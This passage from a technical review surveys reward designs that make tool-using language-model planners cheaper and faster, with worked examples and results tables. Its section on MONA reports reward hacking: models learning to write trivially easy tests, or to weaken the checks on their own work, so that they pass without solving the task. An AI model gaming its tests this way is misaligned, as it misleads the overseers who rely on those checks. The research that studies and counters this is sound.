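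Wang and colleagues summarise their results with tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. For the 7B model trained with PPO, it rose from 0.136 to 0.429 on NQ, an increase of 215 percent. The measure is easy to misread because it can rise while accuracy falls. It rose by 51 percent for the 3B model whose accuracy on NQ dropped from 0.403 to 0.355. A model that made one search across a thousand questions and answered 200 correctly would have a productivity of 200, hundreds of times that of any planner in the table.

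Comparing individual answers is more informative. On NQ, the 7B model trained with PPO gave the same answer as Search-R1 with fewer searches in 86 percent of cases. It was right and Search-R1 wrong in 6.5 percent, and the reverse was true in 6.9 percent. On five sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, it was more accurate than Search-R1 on all five and averaged between 1.1 and 1.9 searches, against 3.3 to 4.3 for Search-R1.

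Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the model to search only when it lacked knowledge and to make every search count. These instructions could have caused some of the reduction in searches.

A second set of experiments left the prompt unchanged and had models write and run code to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The baseline was ToRL, another method with a success-only reward. A 7B mathematics model solved 36.7 percent of the 2024 problems with either method, but OTC-PO reduced its code calls from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem. On the 2025 problems, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and accuracy from 26.7 to 23.3 percent. For a 1.5B model, OTC-PO cut calls by about half in both years, and accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 percent.

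Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a drop of 3.3 points is one problem. *AdaTIR* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports a 14.2 percent accuracy loss for OTC-PO on a 1.5B model, which matches that one-problem difference expressed as a proportion. The tests are too small to show whether accuracy really fell, but the drop in calls is large and can't have come from a new prompt.

Other results in the paper are a reason to be cautious about small differences. When Wang and colleagues doubled α for the 7B model trained with PPO, accuracy on NQ fell from 0.446 to 0.354 and searches rose from 1.04 to 1.57. Doubling α doubles every reward but doesn't change which trajectory is better, so the drop in accuracy must have come from the training process or from chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger rewards made training less stable, because one extra call could change the reward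 a lot.

The starting model also affected the number of searches. With GRPO, an instruction-tuned version of the 7B model averaged 1.96 searches on HotpotQA, against 1.01 for the base model, and was slightly more accurate (0.386 against 0.366). Wang and colleagues think instruction tuning left it with a tendency to call tools. This supports the idea that RLTF's expensive plans came partly from its starting model.

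Another research team tested a similar end-of-plan reward in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026). The number of tool calls is in the denominator, so each extra call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The trained models made 72 percent fewer calls than the average of the comparison methods, with similar performance. OTC-PO made even fewer calls in the same tests but performed worse.

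*CARE-PO* (2026) criticises OTC-PO's target because it comes from the model's own attempts and drifts as the model changes. Using a running minimum as the target is also risky, because one lucky guess without a search would set it to zero for the rest of training.

### Removing only the efficiency term

In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the same efficiency term more cleanly. They trained models to decide whether the evidence in a scientific paper supports or refutes a claim. The models could call tools that extract a row or column from a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure.

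Zhou and colleagues used GRPO and multiplied the rewards for a correct answer and proper format by OTC-PO's term, whose target they took from each group of attempts. They did not multiply the smaller penalties for overlong responses and faulty tool calls by this term. The algorithm combined everything into one score after the attempt finished.

They then trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B without the efficiency term and kept the other parts of the reward and the test conditions the same.

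| | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per example | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on SciVer | 76.96% | 81.20% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.47% | 78.61% |
| Average response length | 2,760 tokens | 1,362 tokens |

Tool calls fell by 30 percent and accuracy rose by four to five points on both sets of claims. Neither the reward timing nor the prompt changed, so this is good evidence that a late reward can cut tool use without reducing accuracy. However, the prompt encouraged tool use, which gave the model trained without the cost term more opportunity to make unnecessary calls.

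The reason accuracy improved is less clear. Zhou and colleagues think the term trains the model to reason more economically. It could also have helped in groups where every answer was correct, which would otherwise give the model little to learn from. Long responses may also have reached the 4,096-token training limit more often before giving an answer. VTool-R1, a method with different tools and no reward for efficiency, matched the 81.20 percent on SciVer and scored about two points lower on MuSciClaims. A model can therefore reach similar accuracy without the term on at least one of the two sets.

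### Completion time in MiniMax's M2 models

The tasks in these experiments need only a few calls, but commercial agents can run for hours. Two Chinese developers have described how they take time into account when training such agents. One of them, MiniMax, describes its training system in *Forge*. Much like Wang and colleagues, it argues that rewarding only correctness ignores delay and so produces agents that are correct but slow.

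*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, gives its reward for speed as

$$r_t^{\text{speed}} = h\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

The numerator is the time the whole attempt took, the denominator is a reference time, and *h* is a function that falls as the ratio rises. If the reference is 30 minutes, an attempt that takes 20 minutes gets a higher reward than one that takes 40. The measured time includes waiting for tools, so a model can increase its reward by running independent tool calls in parallel. CATP-LLM's reward gave no such incentive because it depended on price rather than time.

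MiniMax doesn't rely on one final score, however. Its trajectories can contain thousands of actions and up to 192,000 tokens, and the company considers a reward for the outcome alone too weak a guide to which actions helped. The full reward at each step is

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures task performance, and α and β set the weight of the other two. The process reward gives feedback during the attempt. It penalises faults such as mixing languages or misformatting a tool call, and rewards well-structured reasoning. These examples concern how the model carries out a step, not whether a tool call was worth its cost.

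MiniMax also uses reward-to-go, its name for the return from each step onwards. This helps assign credit for the process rewards, because an earlier formatting error doesn't lower a later step's return. It probably helps less with the speed reward. The formula attaches that reward to a step, but the completion time is known only when the attempt ends. If the model receives the whole speed reward then, every action's return includes it, whichever action caused the delay. MiniMax's method therefore combines step-level feedback on conduct with what appears to be a late reward for speed.

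MiniMax's announcement of M2.5 compares the model with its predecessor, M2.1, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The average time per task fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, a 27 percent reduction that the company describes as 37 percent faster. Token use fell by only about 5 percent, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million per task, so most of the time saved must have come from something other than shorter output. MiniMax mentions better parallel tool calling. On several search benchmarks, M2.5 also got better results with about 20 percent fewer rounds of searching.

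A reward for speed should produce improvements like these, but MiniMax credits them to better division of tasks, more efficient use of tokens and faster serving of the model. M2.5's training also changed in other ways. MiniMax hasn't published an ablation that removes only the speed reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the 8.5 minutes is due to that reward.

### A temporary reward for parallel work in Kimi K2.5

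*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a reward for dividing work among several agents. A main model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and can start subagents that work on them at the same time. The Kimi team trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed during this training, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well.

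The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, the second for subtasks they complete, and the third for the quality of the final result. The team added the first because orchestrators tended to settle into doing everything with a single agent, which the report calls serial collapse. The second discourages the orchestrator from starting many subagents with no useful work to do. During training, the team gradually reduced the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the task result.

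Serial collapse, in which the model used too few agents, complicates the claim that success-only rewards lead to plans that use a lot of computation. It made the model slow but could also have kept total computation down. The temporary reward encouraged the model to try using more agents, an approach it might otherwise have missed.

Moonshot AI also limits how long a task can take, measured in what it calls critical steps:

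$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

At each stage *t*, the critical steps are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents, which take 4, 6 and 10 steps. The total is 21 steps, of which 1 + 10 = 11 are critical. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents would reduce the critical steps to 7 and leave the total at 21. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 10 steps to the original three would raise the total to 31 and leave the critical steps at 11. The limit on critical steps therefore controls waiting time but not fees. It is also a fixed budget that the orchestrator has to plan within, even after the two extra rewards are gone.

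On tasks that require searching many sources, the system cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which combines completeness and precision, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. These gains reflect the whole multi-agent system, so to isolate the effect of the reward for parallel work, Moonshot AI would have to compare the system with one whose orchestrator was trained without that reward. The review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the company's public material doesn't include enough detail on ablations, data or the training algorithm for others to reproduce the result.

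Outside tests also suggest that the number of agents running at once is an imperfect guide to speed. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time compared with running the same work in sequence.

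## The view that each step should be judged for its usefulness

A reward that counts tool calls or adds up fees measures a plan's cost, but it doesn't show which calls were worth making. Suppose a model answers the same question correctly twice, running two searches each time. Both searches are necessary in the first attempt, but in the second the model could have produced one of the facts without searching. A rule that counts calls gives both attempts the same reward. CATP-LLM's step costs have the same limitation, because super-resolution costs 0.30 whether or not the photograph needs sharpening.

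Some researchers therefore argue that a planner needs feedback on whether each step was useful, even though such feedback is harder to provide than a cost for each step.

### Checking the steps of a mathematical solution

The idea grew out of work on mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model on grade-school problems. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others learned from human-written solutions or from human judgements of each step. The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers (16.6 percent for outcomes and 14.8 percent for steps in one comparison).

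The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4 percent of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a mistake along the way, compared with 3.8 percent for the best model trained on steps. The first figure is rough, ranging from 2.1 percent if both raters had to find the mistake to 22.8 percent if only one did. Training against a second model, which had learned to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right, reduced the rate to 5.5 percent, so much of the benefit did not require anyone to label steps.

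Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, with 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one judge on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The judge trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the judge trained on final answers.

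Lightman and colleagues' result is about choosing between finished solutions, because they didn't use either judge to train the model that wrote them. Both studies were also mainly about whether a step was correct, but a tool call can be correct and still unnecessary, for example when a search returns a true, relevant fact that the model already knew.

In 2025 many developers moved away from judging steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described training with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The company avoided learned judges of both outcomes and steps because it had found that models could exploit them in large-scale training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says that DeepSeek tried step judges early on and dropped them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and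 to tell whether an intermediate step is right.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, attributes the growing use of rule-based rewards to R1's success. Search-R1, the success-only baseline in the OTC-PO experiments, applied the same approach to search. Steps are also harder to judge in tool use than in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the attempt's outcome.

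### Unnecessary and missing searches in HiPRAG

In October 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a team unconnected with CATP-LLM, described in *HiPRAG* a way to judge searches without anyone labelling them. They trained models to answer factual questions and write their reasoning as a list of separate steps. In each step the model either searches or relies on its existing knowledge, then writes a short conclusion.

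To detect an unnecessary search, a program gives the search query to the same model as a question, without any search results. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, compares this answer with the conclusion the first model reached after searching. If they mean the same thing, the search counts as unnecessary. To detect a missing search, GPT-5 mini checks each step in which the model didn't search. If the step contains a factual or logical error, the model should have searched.

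The first test measures whether the model could already answer its query without searching, which isn't quite the same as whether the search was useful. One example in the paper asks where the performer of the song "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. A model trained without the new reward ignored the name in brackets, found three other artists with a song called "Slow Down", and looked up where each was born. The test counted the last of these searches as unnecessary because the model could already give Selena Gomez's birthplace. If it couldn't, the test would have counted the search as necessary, although it was irrelevant to the question. After training with the new reward, a model took the name from the question and needed only one search.

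The judgements then go into the reward for the whole trajectory:

$$R = A(1-\lambda_f)+\lambda_f F+\lambda_p\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *F* does the same for the format. *N* is the number of steps, and *N_good* is the number that pass their test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues set *λ_f* to 0.2 and *λ_p* to 0.4. A correct, well-formatted attempt scores between 1 and 1.4, depending on its steps. A wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2, however good its steps were. They call the bonus gated because a model that searches sparingly but answers wrongly doesn't receive it.

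Unlike the reward in the PPO version of OTC-PO, this reward doesn't fall when a question needs more searches, so five necessary searches earn the same bonus as one. But because the bonus depends on the share of good steps, a model could also raise it by padding the attempt with easy, true statements.

HiPRAG judges the usefulness of each step, but like OTC-PO it gives the model a single reward at the end of the attempt. Suppose a GRPO group contains only two attempts, both correct. The first has two good steps and earns 1.4. The second has two good steps and one unnecessary search, so it earns about 1.27. Their advantages are +1 and −1, and GRPO applies the −1 to all three steps of the second attempt, including the two good ones.

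### What the HiPRAG bonus changed

The baseline in this table used the same output format and the same reward without the bonus, so its reward depended only on correct answers and proper format. Each cell gives the baseline first and HiPRAG second, averaged over seven sets of questions. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The third column shows the share of unnecessary searches, and the fourth the share of steps without a search that should have had one.

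| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Missing searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 59.3% → 64.1% | 6.1% → 4.9% | 47.5% → 38.1% |
| 3B, GRPO | 58.5% → 64.4% | 8.4% → 4.1% | 52.1% → 33.2% |
| 7B, PPO | 53.3% → 64.5% | 7.6% → 6.2% | 33.9% → 29.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 61.2% → 67.2% | 5.2% → 2.3% | 43.3% → 32.6% |

All three measures improved for every model. Unnecessary searches fell from 5.2 percent in the matching baseline to 2.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives a starting figure of over 27 percent, but that figure comes from earlier systems. By this test, models trained only for success rarely searched for things they already knew, but more often failed to search when they should have.

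A further experiment suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from fixing missing searches. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the 3B model only for avoiding unnecessary searches, its accuracy was 58.8 percent, slightly below the baseline, and missing searches rose to 52.7 percent. When they rewarded it only for avoiding missing searches, accuracy rose to 63.3 percent, close to the full method's 64.1 percent, but unnecessary searches rose a little, to 6.6 percent. The first version's rates of unnecessary searches look unreliable because they are identical to the full method's on all seven sets of questions, which may be a copying error.

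The average number of searches per question also fell by 29 percent, from 2.45 with Search-R1 to 1.75 with HiPRAG, using the 3B model and PPO. Removing searches that failed the test can't explain most of this reduction of 0.70, because only about 6 percent of the baseline's searches were unnecessary, or 0.15 per question. The rest may have come from the new output format, which the original Search-R1 didn't use, or from dropping searches like those for the wrong singers' birthplaces, which were useless but could pass the test.

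In a manual check of 200 attempts, the judges' verdicts were right 98.3 percent of the time for unnecessary searches and 95.6 percent for missing ones. But unnecessary searches are so rare that a judge could score almost as well on them by approving every search. If 2.3 percent of searches were unnecessary, such a judge would be right 97.7 percent of the time. A better check would report how many of the searches that the judge rejected were really unnecessary. The method didn't depend much on the choice of judge. Its accuracy fell only from 64.1 to 63.4 percent with much smaller open models as judges. The extra checks took about 13 percent of the training time.

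### Credit for getting closer to the answer

Two methods from 2026 go further than HiPRAG by giving different steps of the same attempt different advantages. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, do this with a map of the facts behind each training question. The map is a graph whose points are people, places and other entities, with links between related ones. One point is the answer. When a search first turns up an entity on the map, the step earns

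$$c = 2^{-d}$$

where *d* is the number of links between that entity and the answer. The model earns the same amount again when it first uses the entity in its reasoning, which rewards it for noticing what it found.

One of the paper's examples is the question of which city the director of *Inception* was born in. Christopher Nolan is one link from London, so finding his name earns 0.5, and finding London earns 1. Suppose the model finds Nolan in its first search, which earns 0.5. In its second step, it uses his name and finds London, which earns 1.5. In its third, it repeats an old search and finds nothing new, which earns 0.

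The training method, Step Advantage Policy Optimization (SAPO), subtracts the attempt's average step score, divides by the standard deviation and limits the result to between −1 and 1. It then combines this step signal, *g*, with the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, *A*:

$$A_t = A+\lambda\,|A|\,g_t$$

With λ at 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues chose, the three steps get these advantages:

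| Step | Score | Step signal | Advantage if *A* = 1 | Advantage if *A* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Nolan | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.87 | −1.13 |
| Uses Nolan, finds London | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Repeats an old search | 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

The final answer still determines whether training makes a step more or less likely, and the map changes only the size of that effect. In a successful attempt, the repeated search therefore gets a positive advantage, a third of the best step's, so training still doesn't directly make the wasted call less likely.

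Liu and colleagues compared SAPO with ordinary GRPO on four difficult search benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SAPO was better on all four, but only by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the gains ranged from 8 points to nearly 28. The largest was on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, where accuracy rose from 14.9 to 42.8 percent.

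That gain depends heavily on how much text the model could process at once. The GRPO model did much worse with a limit of 128,000 tokens, which Liu and colleagues used for the main comparison, than with 64,000. At 64,000, the GRPO model scored 34.2 percent and SAPO scored 37.3. SAPO may have avoided the trouble that the GRPO model had with very long attempts, which would be a real benefit. But Liu and colleagues report single runs, so an unlucky GRPO run could account for part of the difference.

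They don't report how many searches the models made, but SAPO used fewer tokens at the 128,000-token limit. It averaged about 25,000 per question on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, against 48,000 for GRPO, and 29,000 against 38,000 on the English version. SAPO was also more accurate when both models had the same limit on tool calls. With at most four calls, it scored 24.7 percent on BrowseComp, against 11.2 percent for GRPO. These results are consistent with more efficient searching, though the token counts also include the models' own reasoning.

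SAPO adds only about 1 percent to training time because, with the map, no judge has to read the steps. But developers need a known answer and an accurate map for every training question. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the answer point in 30 percent of the maps, SAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on both benchmarks they tested. They also note that the method doesn't suit tasks without a definite answer, so a planner writing a market report, for example, would need another signal.

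### A model that rereads its own failures

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) derive feedback on each step from the model's own probabilities. Before training, another model searches the web for about five short pieces of evidence per question that support the answer without giving the whole route to it. After a failed attempt, a program computes how likely the model was to take each step. It then repeats the calculation with the evidence and a note that the model's answer was wrong added to the prompt. If the evidence makes a step more likely, the step was probably sensible.

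For a failed attempt with a negative advantage *A*, the advantage of each step becomes

$$A_t = A\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{with}}},\ 1+\epsilon\right)$$

Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO) adjusts the penalty on each step by comparing the step's probability with and without the evidence. If the evidence doubles the probability of a step, SSPO halves its penalty. If the evidence makes the step less likely, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by ε.

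SSPO leaves successful attempts unchanged, because Wu, Kuang and colleagues want to preserve different ways of reaching a correct answer. As a result, an unnecessary search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. SSPO therefore helps planners learn more from failures, but it has no direct way to reduce unnecessary steps in successful plans.

The results match this. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 43.6 percent on three search benchmarks and SSPO averaged 46.0. SSPO also learned faster, scoring higher after 100 training steps than GRPO did after 200. But better credit for steps didn't make the searches shorter, as the average number of turns rose slightly, from 20.0 to 20.5.

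Another experiment shows why fewer steps may be the wrong target. On 50 training questions, the model alone was right 46 percent of the time and took 17.7 turns. With the evidence in its prompt, it was right 82 percent of the time and took 3.5 turns. Wu, Kuang and colleagues tried a version of training the model to imitate these short, accurate attempts. On part of BrowseComp, the average number of turns fell from 36.1 under GRPO to 30.9, but accuracy also fell, from 12.8 to 11.8 percent. The model had learned to search less without having the evidence that made the extra searches unnecessary. Whether a search is necessary depends on the information the planner has when it chooses, and a judge who already has the answer can easily underrate the search.

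### How reliable judges of tool calls are

HiPRAG's judges had the fairly simple job of comparing two short answers or checking a fact. Judging a call to a file system or a booking service can be harder. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 984 decisions from four existing tool-use benchmarks. For each decision, the judge sees what has happened so far and has to pick between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

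| Judge | Average accuracy | Accuracy on BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 40.8% |
| Four step judges built for mathematics or web browsing | 49.2% to 52.8% | 36.9% to 53.0% |
| Best judge trained for tool use | 78.6% | 86.4% |

Judges built for mathematics or web browsing did no better than guessing on average, so the success of step judges in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over. The best specialised judge was a small model with 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on part of the data from two of the four benchmarks, including BFCL, which tests function calls, and evaluated it on other examples. It scored 84.7 and 73.3 percent on the two benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

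An example from BFCL shows why these judgements are difficult. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. Copying them straight away matches the user's intention but is wrong, because this copy tool works only on files in the current folder. The correct action is to change folders first, but a judge looking for unnecessary calls could easily mistake that step for waste.

The low scores of the large models on BFCL may partly reflect problems with the labels. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped check the benchmark, along with a third model, and a pair passed automatically only if all three agreed with its label. Strangely, GPT-5 and Claude then chose the labelled action less than half the time. Li and colleagues had people check some of the disputed pairs, and BFCL may contain many of these. The models may instead have judged differently when they had to choose between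 two actions.

In another test, Li and colleagues used the judges to choose the best of eight candidates while an agent worked. Judges that scored below 50 percent on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse than it did without them. The benchmark also tests only whether an action is correct, so it leaves out the additional problem of deciding whether a correct action is worth its cost.

### Approving a step before seeing the result

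A different argument for judging steps comes from AI safety, where the concern is that a planner might find a harmful strategy that earns a high reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where such a strategy takes several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might weaken the test used to check its work and then pass it. People may not notice the strategy, because each step can look harmless.

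Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits an early action with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this connection. Leaving out discounting, the two methods train an action at step *i* to maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{j>i} r_j\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

The first MONA term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval from an overseer, a person or a model that estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn plans with many steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step makes sense.

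In the photograph task, the immediate reward for super-resolution without approval would be −0.15, the charge for using it. If the overseer expects sharpening to raise the caption's score from 0.70 to 0.72, approval adds half of that gain, or 0.01, and the total is −0.14. For the very blurred photograph, where the score would rise from 0.40 to 0.72, approval adds 0.16 and the total is 0.01. Without the approval term, a planner trained this way would learn to call no tools, since each call is charged immediately and the caption is scored only later.

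Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step programming task in which a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. For the first step, another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. For the second step, the reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same step rewards for both methods.

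With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer, so it could pass them with a program that didn't solve the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards during training but wrote programs that did better on the unseen tests. MONA didn't reward it for making the tests easy, because the reward for passing them didn't count towards the step in which it wrote them.

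Step-level feedback alone didn't prevent the problem, since both versions had it. The difference was whether later rewards could influence earlier steps. HiPRAG, SAPO and SSPO all apply the final-answer reward to the whole attempt, so they leave this incentive in place. SAPO also scores a search by what it returned, while MONA requires approval that doesn't depend on an action's actual results. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues found that the problem came back when they based approval on simulated outcomes.

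MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It can also rule out good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

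The same could happen with the cost of plans. An agent might do a lot of work at the start to organise a large collection of documents, so that each later search takes very little. If the overseer doesn't foresee the savings, the agent will learn to avoid that first step, and the whole plan will take more work. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss in exchange for safety, and in early 2025 they recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of the time.

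## Does paying the same reward earlier change what the planner learns?

MONA changes which rewards count towards an early action. Wu and colleagues make a smaller change in CATP-LLM by penalizing the planner during the plan for costs that its final reward would include anyway. If the early penalties add up to the same total, it isn't obvious why the planner should learn anything different.

### Splitting the cost without changing the total

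Let *C*(*pᵢ*) be the cost of the plan after its *i*-th action, starting from *C*(*p*₀) = 0. The marginal cost of an action is the amount it adds, *cᵢ* = *C*(*pᵢ*) − *C*(*pᵢ*₋₁). If the planner pays each marginal cost as it arises, the intermediate amounts cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i=\big(C(p_1)-C(p_0)\big)+\big(C(p_2)-C(p_1)\big)+\dots+\big(C(p_n)-C(p_{n-1})\big)=C(p_n)$$

For Plan B in the photograph example (sharpen, caption, translate), the charges of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 add up to 0.40, the same as a single charge at the end. The task score arrives at the end in both cases, so each plan's total reward is unchanged and the same plan is still best.

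This also holds partway through a plan. Once super-resolution has run, early charging raises the return of every continuation by the same 0.15, so their ranking does not change.

The tools' separate running times don't have to add up to the user's total wait. When a three-second repair and a two-second description run in parallel, the user waits three seconds. If the planner adds the repair first, the repair adds three seconds and the description adds none. If it adds the description first, the description adds two seconds and the repair adds one. The order changes how much time each tool adds, but not the total.

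Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A developer can choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. The developer then adds this amount to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when later rewards count in full. Adding *F* doesn't change which policy is best. To get the marginal charges, the developer sets Φ to minus the weighted cost of the plan so far, and to zero once the plan has ended. The reward for each tool call is then reduced by that call's weighted cost. At the end, *F* adds back the earlier charges so that they aren't counted twice when the final reward deducts them.

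*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) uses a related idea called return equivalence. Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, so they have the same best policies. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return from the trajectory so far and rewards each action by the change in that prediction. If the network had learned that super-resolution usually lowers the final reward, choosing it would bring an immediate penalty.

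A network like RUDDER's would be more useful for the task score than for tool costs, which a program can measure directly.

### When later rewards count for less

With a discount factor below 1, moving a cost earlier makes it count for more. As an example, Plan A's caption for a third photograph scores 0.60 and Plan B's scores 1.00. In the table, the planner takes one action for each tool and one to end the plan, and each action of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent.

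| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, either timing | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| γ = 0.9, whole reward at the end | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| γ = 0.9, each tool charged when it runs | 0.195 | 0.171 |

Plan B is better in the first two rows but worse in the third, because its largest cost comes at the start and is not discounted, while its caption score comes last and is discounted by 27 percent. A developer can avoid this reversal by using Ng, Harada and Russell's formula with the discount factor included, which makes the penalty for an action proportional to γ*C*(*pᵢ*) − *C*(*pᵢ*₋₁).

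The problem doesn't arise in CATP-LLM because its return is an undiscounted sum of rewards. CATP-LLM uses the algorithm from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which describes not needing a discount as an advantage because discounting can lead to short-sighted behaviour.

### Less noise in the later decisions

Earlier penalties can help a model find the best plan from fewer attempts, even when they don't change which plan is best. In its simplest form, REINFORCE multiplies the update for each action by the reward of the whole trajectory. But an action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can instead use reward-to-go, which is the return from that action onwards. This removes some of the random variation in the updates without changing their average.

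With an end-of-plan reward, nothing can be removed from a decision's return, because all of the reward comes after every decision. Suppose half of the attempts at the original photograph follow Plan A and half follow Plan B. If the whole reward comes at the end, the captioner call has a return of 0.30 in Plan A and 0.16 in Plan B. If each tool's charge comes when that tool runs, the returns are 0.30 and 0.31. The gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01, and the remaining 0.01 reflects the slightly better caption from the sharpened image.

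By a rough calculation, counting each tool's cost at its own step instead of at the end could remove about half of the variance that comes from cost in a long plan. That is about as much as doubling the number of attempts would remove. Suppose a plan has *n* tools whose costs vary independently and by similar amounts. If all the costs are counted at the end, the return for every decision includes the variation of all *n* costs. If each cost is counted at its own step, the return for decision *t* includes only the *n* − *t* + 1 costs still to come, or (*n* + 1)/2 on average. The variation in the task score remains, because that reward still comes at the end.

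PPO can get much of this benefit without early charges. Its second network can learn to predict a lower return after a call to super-resolution, and subtracting that prediction then removes the effect of money already spent. With early charges, the network doesn't have to learn this.

In standard GRPO, giving the same reward earlier doesn't change what the planner learns. The algorithm adds up a trajectory's rewards and assigns every token the same advantage, so the update depends on the total reward and not on when it arrives. A developer who wants timing to matter has to change the algorithm as well.

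The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* would respond to timing, but it also changes the totals. It subtracts the average step reward from every step before adding up the rewards for the remaining steps. For the third photograph, Plan A's step rewards are −0.03, −0.02 and 0.30, and Plan B's are −0.15, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.50. The average of all seven is 0.079. After subtraction, Plan A's total falls from 0.25 to 0.014, and Plan B's falls further, from 0.30 to −0.014, because it has one more step. The update would therefore favour Plan A's first action, although Plan B has the higher reward. Adding up the rewards before comparing the returns would avoid this.

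### Late rewards with two learning algorithms

In practice, the effect of a delay depends heavily on the algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by moving all the reward in each recorded attempt to the last step. They compared a decision transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action partly from its own estimate for the next action. A score of 100 matches an expert policy.

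| Recorded attempts | Decision transformer, early → late | CQL, early → late | Imitation, no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of average and expert | 107.6 → 107.3 | 111.0 → 9.0 | 59.9 |
| Average | 67.6 → 60.7 | 58.0 → 5.2 | 63.9 |
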